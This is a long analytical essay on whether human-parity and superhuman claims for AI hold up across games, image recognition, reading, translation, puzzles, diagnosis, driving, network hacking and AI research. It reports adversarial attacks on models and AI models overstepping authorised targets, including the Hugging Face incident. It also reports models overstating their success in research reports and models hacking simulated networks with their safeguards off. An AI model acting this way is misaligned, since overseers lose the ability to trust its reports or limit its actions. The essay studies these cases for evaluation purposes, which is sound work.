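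The games also test whether people can find an exploit. By December 2025 the odds bots had played more than a million games, many of them against repeat opponents. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 points to 14. Xiong had lost on his first day and said practice against other odds bots had helped.

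Closed positions no longer seemed to favour the human. Leela often played for them, because they made it harder for an opponent with many extra pieces to break through. Players found they could draw fairly easily by repeating moves, since Leela usually allowed this when it was far behind, but a draw wouldn't win the prize.

Current engines can still lose to each other. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, beat another engine, Reckless, 59–41 in a championship final in April 2026. According to Blass's *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), the engine Leela had lost the previous six finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48. Leela therefore doesn't play perfectly, but Stockfish won by playing better chess, so its victory was not an exploit like Pelrine's wins.

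### What Go lacked

A proof or a computed bound applies to every opponent, including those who use strategies nobody has thought of yet. Go programs had neither a proof nor a bound. Chess is also far too large to solve by the method used for checkers, but chess engines have another advantage over Go programs.

Conventional chess engines such as Stockfish examine a huge number of positions and discard moves only when a quick check suggests they don't matter. When few pieces are left, engines can also look up exact results in databases like those in the checkers proof. An engine can therefore misjudge a position and still avoid a mistake, because it searches far enough ahead to find the harmful consequences.

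Go allows many more moves on each turn than chess, so KataGo relies on its network to select which ones to examine. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe when it isn't, the search devotes few visits to moves that would save it. That may be why KataGo still chose losing moves in all five positions that Wang and colleagues tested with a billion visits. But search can't fully explain the difference between the two games, because Leela also uses a network to guide its search, and no similar weakness in its chess has become widely known.

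People had tried to beat Go programs for years. But KataGo's users mostly played moves they believed were good, and a professional would have no reason to try the poor moves that begin the ring attack. More years of ordinary games would probably not have uncovered the weakness.

Chess players had more reason than Go players to look for strange weaknesses in the programs they faced. For about a decade after Deep Blue's victory, the best of them were close enough to the engines that a trick could decide a game, so they steered towards positions that engines misjudged. Go had almost no such period, because its programs went from losing to professionals to beating all of them within about two years. A program's record against humans is much better evidence of superiority when its opponents were looking for mistakes that wouldn't come up in normal play.

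Even in chess, people did most of the searching for weaknesses. A program could play a million games against Stockfish to find one weakness, as the adversary did against KataGo, but nobody appears to have published such an attack on a current engine. Poker researchers use the method routinely. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes programs trained to exploit Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, in a small three-player version of the game. They won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. The paper treats these winnings as a lower bound on how exploitable Solly is, since a better exploiter might win more. Similarly, a failed attack on Stockfish wouldn't rule out a better one succeeding, but it would still test the engine harder than any grandmaster could.

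## What became of human-parity claims in vision and language?

Programs that label photographs or answer questions are usually tested on a fixed list of inputs, unlike game programs, which face opponents who react to them. Researchers compare the program's score with a human score on all or part of the same list. From 2015 onwards, companies and universities used such comparisons to announce that machines had matched people at recognising images, reading and translating.

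An exploit undermined the human-parity claims about reading, and weak human baselines undermined those about image recognition and a later set of language tests. The claim about translation was premature, but machines have since caught up with human translators in several language pairs.

### The human score on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, including 118 for dogs. Its annual contest allowed a system five guesses per photograph and counted it correct if any guess matched the label. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported that a combination of six neural networks got 4.94% of the 100,000 test images wrong, compared with a human error rate of 5.1%. They believed this was the first published case of a machine surpassing people on the contest.

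The human figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which reports how two people did on the test. They chose from an on-screen list of all the classes, with 13 sample photographs of each. The first person practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, often because the right class had not occurred to them. "Human-level performance" on ImageNet was therefore the score of one well-practised person. The winner of the 2014 contest would already have counted as superhuman by the second person's score, because it got only about 5.8% of the same 258 images wrong.

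The networks also led by only 0.16 percentage points, or two or three images in 1,500. With that many images, chance alone makes an error rate of 5.1% uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that the result did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general. Their networks could tell similar species apart, which most people find hard, but they got 49% of the letter openers wrong and missed spotlights that a person would have recognised easily.

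### A new test set and a new human baseline

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether image classifiers would score as well on new photographs. They collected 10,000 from the same website and period as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Every model did worse. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% when it had one guess per image, and from 96% to 90% when it had five. The five-guess drop equaled about five years of progress.

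The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than the older ones did, and the ranking barely changed. If researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest photographs.

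Part of the drop came from how the two sets were matched. Recht and colleagues matched them by the share of workers, out of about ten per photograph, who agreed that the photograph fitted its label. With so few workers, some photographs got a high share by luck, which made the new set less clear-cut than it seemed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that using five workers instead of ten widened the gap between the sets from 12 points to 14, as expected if chance contributed to the drop.

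If the new photographs were simply harder, people should have done worse on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five of its own authors. Three of them first recorded every class that each of about 40,000 images could reasonably belong to, because nearly a fifth of the images had more than one right answer. All five then practised on a separate set of 3,000 images, wrote a guide to the confusing classes, and labelled 1,000 images from each test set. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly with one guess.

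| Labeller | Original set | Rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| Best person on the original set | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Weakest person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, an older standard model | 84.2% | 75.7% |

Each person's score changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the models' scores fell by roughly 5 to 8 points. Even models trained on 1,000 times as much data showed the drop. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both sets, while the best model fell from 95% to 89%.

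By this measure, the five people were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, so the original claim was wrong when it appeared. Three of the five had seen the test images while preparing the labels, although they waited six months before training for the test. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, because the two who had not seen the images also beat the best model. But all five had trained for weeks, so the results don't show that an ordinary person would have done as well.

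### Adversarial examples

The rebuilt test set contained ordinary photographs. An attacker can cause far more errors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A network identified a photograph of a panda with 58% confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to notice, it identified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence. They made the noise by calculating how each pixel affected the network's error, then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increased it.

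Like the adversarial policies that beat KataGo, this attack targets one model. The ImageNet claims were about average-case performance, which doesn't cover such inputs. The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because nobody can calculate the same kind of noise for a human brain. Shankar and colleagues mention an experiment in which altered images fooled both models and people, but the people only when they had little time to look.

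### Image recognition since 2020

Models eventually caught up with people on the original ImageNet task. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review, reported that the best models were at least 97% accurate when a photograph could have several correct labels, about level with the best person in Shankar and colleagues' study. Nearly half of the models' supposed mistakes turned out to be acceptable answers. But human reviewers found 40% of the supposed mistakes obviously wrong, so the models still made some errors that people would not.

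ImageNet's labels were worse than most of its users had assumed. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The score of EVA-02, a specialised image model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the original labellers' habits as well as what the objects looked like. On single-object images where the old and new labels disagreed, it scored 36% and GPT-5.4 scored 46%. A high score on the old test therefore partly reflected agreement with errors in the original labels.

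Bad labels can also make machines look worse than they are. Some researchers build difficult tests by collecting images that models get wrong, but this also picks up images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabelled. Part of that estimate again depends on one volunteer, who labelled a sample.

General-purpose models can now do much more with a photograph than label it. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with human scores from existing benchmarks. These are some of the results for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest overall.

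| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Recognising text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Rasheed and colleagues preferred benchmarks that current models had not yet mastered, so the scores probably understate how well the models do on everyday images. The human scores come from many separate studies and don't describe any one group of people. On medical images, for instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 against a human score of 45.5, a gap that may depend as much on who took the test as on how good the model is.

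The choice of questions can greatly affect how well models score. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions, keeping only those that three ordinary people had all answered correctly, and then removed questions that were already easy for models. GPT-6 Astra came first among eight models, but with three attempts at each question it solved only 65.6% overall and 27.5% of the counting problems. This selection presumably explains much of the difference between 27.5% and the 82.7% in the table above.

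HumanSightBench shows that the best models still fail on many questions that people find easy. It doesn't show how often they would fail on a random sample of such questions. The benchmark included only questions that the people tested answered correctly, so their perfect score doesn't measure human accuracy. The evidence supports the claim that machines have matched trained people at sorting ImageNet's photographs, but not the broader claim that they see better than people.

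### Reading and one distracting sentence

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase in the passage. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft gave exactly the expected phrase 82.44% and 82.65% of the time, compared with 82.30% for people. Newspapers reported that machines could now read better than people. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, people still led by about 91 to 89.

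The human score on SQuAD was an odd standard for reading because it measured how closely one online worker's answer matched those of other workers. Someone who understood the passage perfectly but included an extra word could therefore be marked wrong. A program trained on tens of thousands of these answers could learn where workers usually began and ended a phrase, which has little to do with understanding.

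Jia and Liang (2017) had also published an exploit six months earlier, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage made clear that it was John Elway. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn the number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program that had answered correctly now chose Jeff Dean.

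To produce the distracting sentences, Jia and Liang changed the names and numbers in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. Online workers then corrected the grammar. They tried several versions against each program and kept the one that lowered its score the most. Across 16 published programs, the average score on the partial-credit measure fell from 75% to 36%. People lost about 13 points under the same procedure, but some of that loss came from answering several versions of each question, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

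Jia and Liang also tried adversarial training, in which a program practises on passages with distracting sentences. The program learned to cope with them, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the passage and used different invented answers. KataGo's developers later had the same problem when they trained it to handle rings of stones.

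Jia and Liang tested older programs than those behind the January 2018 announcements, so their results don't prove that the newer programs had the same weakness. But the announcements were based on ordinary SQuAD questions, which could not show whether the newer programs had overcome that weakness. It was roughly true that the programs matched online workers at picking out phrases, but the claim that they read as well as people went well beyond the evidence.

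### SuperGLUE's human baseline

Researchers responded to rising scores by making harder tests. *SuperGLUE* (2019) combined eight language tasks on which programs based on BERT, a leading model of the time, were nearly 20 points behind people. People kept that lead for less than two years. AI Index (2021), an annual report on progress in the field, records that Microsoft's DeBERTa had reached 90.3, against a human baseline of 89.8. The report adds that the score was an average and that machines had not passed people on every task.

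*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* examined how the human scores in SuperGLUE and SQuAD were produced. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a small part of the test set, while the machines answered all of it. The benchmarks often gave little information about who the people were, how much training they received or what they were paid. Some answers in the official key were also wrong. A machine can learn to reproduce consistent errors from its training examples, whereas a careful person loses marks for answering correctly.

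The comparison was too weak to show whether people or DeBERTa were ahead. A small sample alone can make a half-point difference meaningless. If people answer 100 questions and get 90 right, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, so a machine that scores 90.5% on the full test may be better or worse than they are. The human baseline was also usually an average over paid online workers, and a motivated expert might have done better.

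The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than DeBERTa, and they now clearly outscore people on some reading tests. All six models that Rasheed and colleagues tested beat the human score for documents and charts, by up to 3.5 points. That human score is open to the same questions as SuperGLUE's, but six systems from different companies all scoring above it is better evidence than one system being half a point ahead.

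### Microsoft's translation claim

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the human translators'. Bilingual online workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. A poor evaluation makes parity easier to reach under this definition, because judges who lack experience or see too little of the text may miss a real difference.

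Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human translations. When the translators saw single sentences, they judged the machine more faithful to the Chinese in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%. Someone reading a single sentence can't tell that a program has translated the same name in two ways, or that a pronoun refers to the wrong person. The professionals found the human translations more fluent even in single sentences, which suggests that the judges' expertise mattered as well as the length of the text.

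Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that half of the Chinese test sentences had been written in English and then translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. The machine did about as well as the human translators on these sentences, but the humans were clearly better on sentences originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also saw a larger gap between human and machine than other bilingual judges did.

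Each change moved the result in the same direction. Microsoft had shown only that its program could match human translators when non-professionals judged isolated sentences, many of them unusually easy, so the broader claim of parity was premature.

### Translation today

The annual WMT evaluation has since adopted the stricter conditions. In 2025 the organisers used texts originally written in the source language, supplied whole documents, and employed professional annotators. They picked difficult texts where they had enough to choose from. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group, whose members the judges could not reliably separate, in only six of 15 language pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, was the best machine in 14 pairs.

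The results varied greatly by language. The human translation was alone in the top group from English to Icelandic, where it scored 20 points above Gemini on a 100-point scale, and from English to Japanese. But it fell into the third group from English to Russian and the fourth from English to Serbian. The organisers used several translation agencies, and automatic judges gave the Russian translation the lowest average score of the 13 they assessed. The machines may have beaten a poor translation there rather than the best a Russian translator could produce.

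A second series of WMT results shows this problem in more detail, because annotators marked and graded every error in both the human and machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found that the human translation came first in five of six comparisons in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three they examined from 2024. The exception in the earlier period was Chinese to English in 2023, where the human translation ranked 12th of 16. Microsoft's claim was for the same language direction.

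That ranking may exaggerate the machines' success, because 87% of the passages in the human translation contained at least one error. The 2024 English-to-Spanish result is more convincing, because the human translation ranked eighth of 15 even though only 19% of its passages contained an error.

Automatic scoring at WMT can also mislead. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. In special tests, leading systems still struggled with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Machine translation has overtaken commissioned human translation in many ordinary cases, but not in every language or for every kind of text.

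### Translators who use machines

The human baseline is now changing. According to WMT (2026), the reference translations for the 2026 evaluation are machine output that people have corrected or an automatic process has selected. Ten language pairs had no human reference. *In the Blind* (2026) describes how a team made substitutes by choosing among translations from seven models. Human judges later rated these substitutes level with the strongest competing systems where the team's method had kept a leading model's output, and up to 17 points lower where it had not.

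People who correct a machine's translation may now do better than people who translate from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge gave corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every machine, compared with 13.3 for human translations from scratch. The researchers warn that the judge may be biased toward translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine translations usually do. If human judges agree with the ranking, anyone claiming superhuman translation will have to specify whether the human translators were allowed to use a machine.

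### Claims that were early and claims that were wrong

A premature claim of human parity can later come true even if the original experiment was flawed. This happened with ImageNet by about 2022 and with translation in many language pairs by 2024 or 2025. The critics of Microsoft's claim were right about the system they tested, but their results could not show how long people would stay ahead. Parity claims that critics find flawed today will probably come true too, perhaps more quickly.

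A higher score on ordinary questions doesn't show whether a carefully chosen sentence or noise pattern would still defeat a better system. To find out, researchers have to run new attacks on it, as they did with KataGo. Most of the tests that established parity in images, reading and translation did not include such attacks, so they support claims only about average-case performance.

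## Are the claims of 2025 and 2026 holding up?

The claims of 2025 and 2026 cover broader work than labelling photographs or picking phrases out of a passage. Companies and researchers compared AI systems with people at learning unfamiliar games, diagnosing patients, driving taxis and doing research. Most of the systems did what their developers reported. How strongly each result supports a claim of superhuman performance depends mainly on which people took part and what they were allowed to use.

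### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this set of 135 puzzle games in March 2026. The player knows which actions are available but has to work out the rules and the goal. Later levels of each game combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI needs $a$, its score for that level is

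$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Caps prevent very fast play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones.

OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score and another of 62.7%, which the same model got on the same hidden games with a different harness.

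A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

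OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled with the official harness of the time. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves from long games. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

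Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses suit different comparisons. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

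The Provider Adapter seems the better choice for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their earlier thinking and a model that loses its reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage. The human players could not write and run code, however. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up that allowed this, but warns that those results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools.

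A harness can also contain so much human advice that the score no longer measures the model's own ability. Researchers built one around a few of the public games, and it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these puzzles, so Astra's score doesn't have this problem.

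Other models have since done about as well. The table combines the standard-harness scores in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the best scores ARC Prize lists. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's own analysis.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

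### Who set the human baseline?

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, and usually ten to 15 people tried each one. ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two people beat each game. But on the public games, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

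The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a higher standard than the average across all testers, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

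This is much better evidence than the ImageNet claim had, which relied on a single well-practised labeller. Astra learned these games in fewer moves than ordinary people who also managed to learn them. However, the human baseline on the hardest levels may come from only two or three people, and the study did not specifically recruit expert puzzle players. Astra was also much more expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

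ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, called Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but thought the key question was how robust its ability would prove. Several models from three companies now score above 97%, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. However, nobody appears to have published games designed to defeat Astra, so its worst-case performance is unknown.

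The result is stronger evidence because ARC Prize ran the test itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five measures had changed within hours. Astra's reported rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the set-up, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. That may be true, but a lead of two or three points in a company's own table is weak evidence if the figures can move that much.

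A model can also raise its score by cheating on a test. After its models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models overstep their instructions when a task is hard or impossible. In this evaluation, without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When a model that oversteps this often gets a high score, evaluators need to check how it did so.

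### Do machines diagnose better than doctors?

In 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla surveyed hundreds of studies for the Journal of the American Medical Association and concluded that AI working alone would probably do better at the intellectual parts of medicine than doctors, even doctors who use AI. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments and others contradicted the conclusion. Landymore (2026) reports both sides in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*.

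A Microsoft study from the previous year shows why the two sides can disagree about strong results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a kind of game. The player starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price, before settling on a diagnosis. One language model holds the case file and reveals only what the player asks for. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

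Microsoft's system made one language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diseases, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. It diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 experienced doctors from the United States and Britain, and it spent less on tests. A more expensive version reached 85.5%.

The doctors could not use search engines, language models, textbooks or colleagues. This kept them from finding the published cases online, but it also took away the help they would normally rely on with a baffling patient. All were generalists, who would usually send such a patient to a specialist. The study therefore supports the claim that the system beats unaided generalists at exceptionally hard written cases. A search engine might not have closed the 60-point gap, but the study didn't measure how much it would have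 helped.

The cases also included no healthy people and nobody with a minor complaint. Doctors spend much of their day recognising that nothing serious is wrong, and a system that is excellent at identifying rare diseases could still diagnose them in people who don't have them.

Exam scores raise a different doubt, because a model may get some questions right by recognising familiar answers. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A candidate who understands the case should reject the remaining options and choose the new one. All six models did worse on the 68 altered questions than on the originals, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. This suggests that some of them had relied partly on recognising familiar answers.

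The altered questions may simply be harder, because ruling out every option takes more knowledge than spotting the right one. Doctors' scores on both versions would have settled this, as people's scores did for the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the study did not include them. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure is a reason to run the same test on current systems but weak evidence of how those systems would do.

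Whyte's objection about contradictory studies is stronger. One of the studies he mentioned found that most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, had measured this problem with 1,298 members of the British public. Given a written description of a patient, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who described the same situation to a model in their own words identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources.

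The models in that experiment are also out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, a system that beats doctors on complete written cases can fail with patients who leave out the important symptom. Emanuel and Khosla's claim covers both getting information from patients and diagnosing them, so it needs support from trials with real patients. The narrower claim about written cases looks much safer and will probably get stronger.

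### Fewer crashes and stopped school buses

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's researchers, compares the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities and on the same kinds of road. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury.

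Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can examine the same records. Crashes by human drivers are harder to count because many minor ones go unreported, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. Serious crashes rarely go unreported, but there are so few of them that the 85% figure is much less precise. Deaths are too rare, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers, for the study to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

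American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus. At least five came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo announced a recall that December, which consisted of another software update, but the district recorded more violations in January 2026.

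The violations are consistent with the crash figures. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, but usually no child is crossing, so a car can do it repeatedly without causing a crash. A taxi also encounters buses with their stop signs out on only a tiny share of its miles, so even a serious weakness in this situation would hardly affect an average over 56.7 million miles.

People also pass stopped buses, and surveys of American bus drivers suggest that they do so tens of millions of times a year. Nineteen violations therefore don't show that Waymo is worse than people even at stopping for buses. But unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to recur across the fleet until engineers correct it. A police official for the Austin district made a similar point when he said that 98% of drivers fined for passing a stopped bus are never fined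 for it again.

Shared software can also make many cars fail at once. When a power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars could handle one dark traffic light, but they sent Waymo's staff so many confirmation requests at once that the replies came too slowly.

The claim that Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than human drivers in the same places has held up well. It is a claim about average performance, which is mostly what matters to a passenger choosing how to get home. A city deciding whether to allow thousands of the cars also has to consider how they behave around school buses and during power cuts.

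### Breaking into computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into a much harder network called Zero Energy (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own.

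GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

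The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. The result shows that the models can complete a long and difficult attack without human help, but not how often the same attack would work outside a simulation, where a security team might notice the intruder and shut it out.

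These counts compare the models with one another, so they do not amount to a claim that any model has surpassed humans. To make that claim, the institute would need to give skilled human attackers the same network, the same head start and a stated amount of time. A human team would find it hard to match five hours and $50, but being faster and cheaper is a different claim from being more skilled.

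A second set of tests suggests that the models still have limits. OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on one hacking test, ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used challenges based on real software and hardware, and found much more mixed results:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

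Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult. But it solved none of the elite challenges, a limit that a perfect score on an easier test could not have revealed. Such scores also go out of date quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the founder of a company that sells automated red-teaming, which uses AI to search for weaknesses, who says its agents beat every public hacking test within four weeks.

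### Doing research on AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that they succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about that long.

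A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, and a 50% success rate means the model fails half the time. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model could replace someone for 27 hours of ordinary work, where the goal may be vague and nobody can immediately tell whether the result is right. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a claim to match people is easier to establish when a computer can check the answer.

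Inventing a new research method was much harder for the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to improve on an existing way of training AI. People had recently found a better method, which the models hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their success in their written reports.

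Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. Both models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it. This problem will recur because each published discovery can become part of the next model's training. Researchers need unpublished discoveries to test whether models can make them independently, and each one is useful only until models have been exposed to it.

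In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that other scientists had investigated but not yet published on. The models did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both of the agents' results. Two questions are too few to give a reliable failure rate, though the outcome fits Epoch AI's finding that current models complete experiments more easily than they draw sound conclusions from them.

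METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible. The models have caught up with skilled people on many well-defined tasks, but those Epoch AI tested were far behind the best human work on one open-ended problem. They were already a generation old by December 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how long people will keep that lead.

### Proofs that a computer can check

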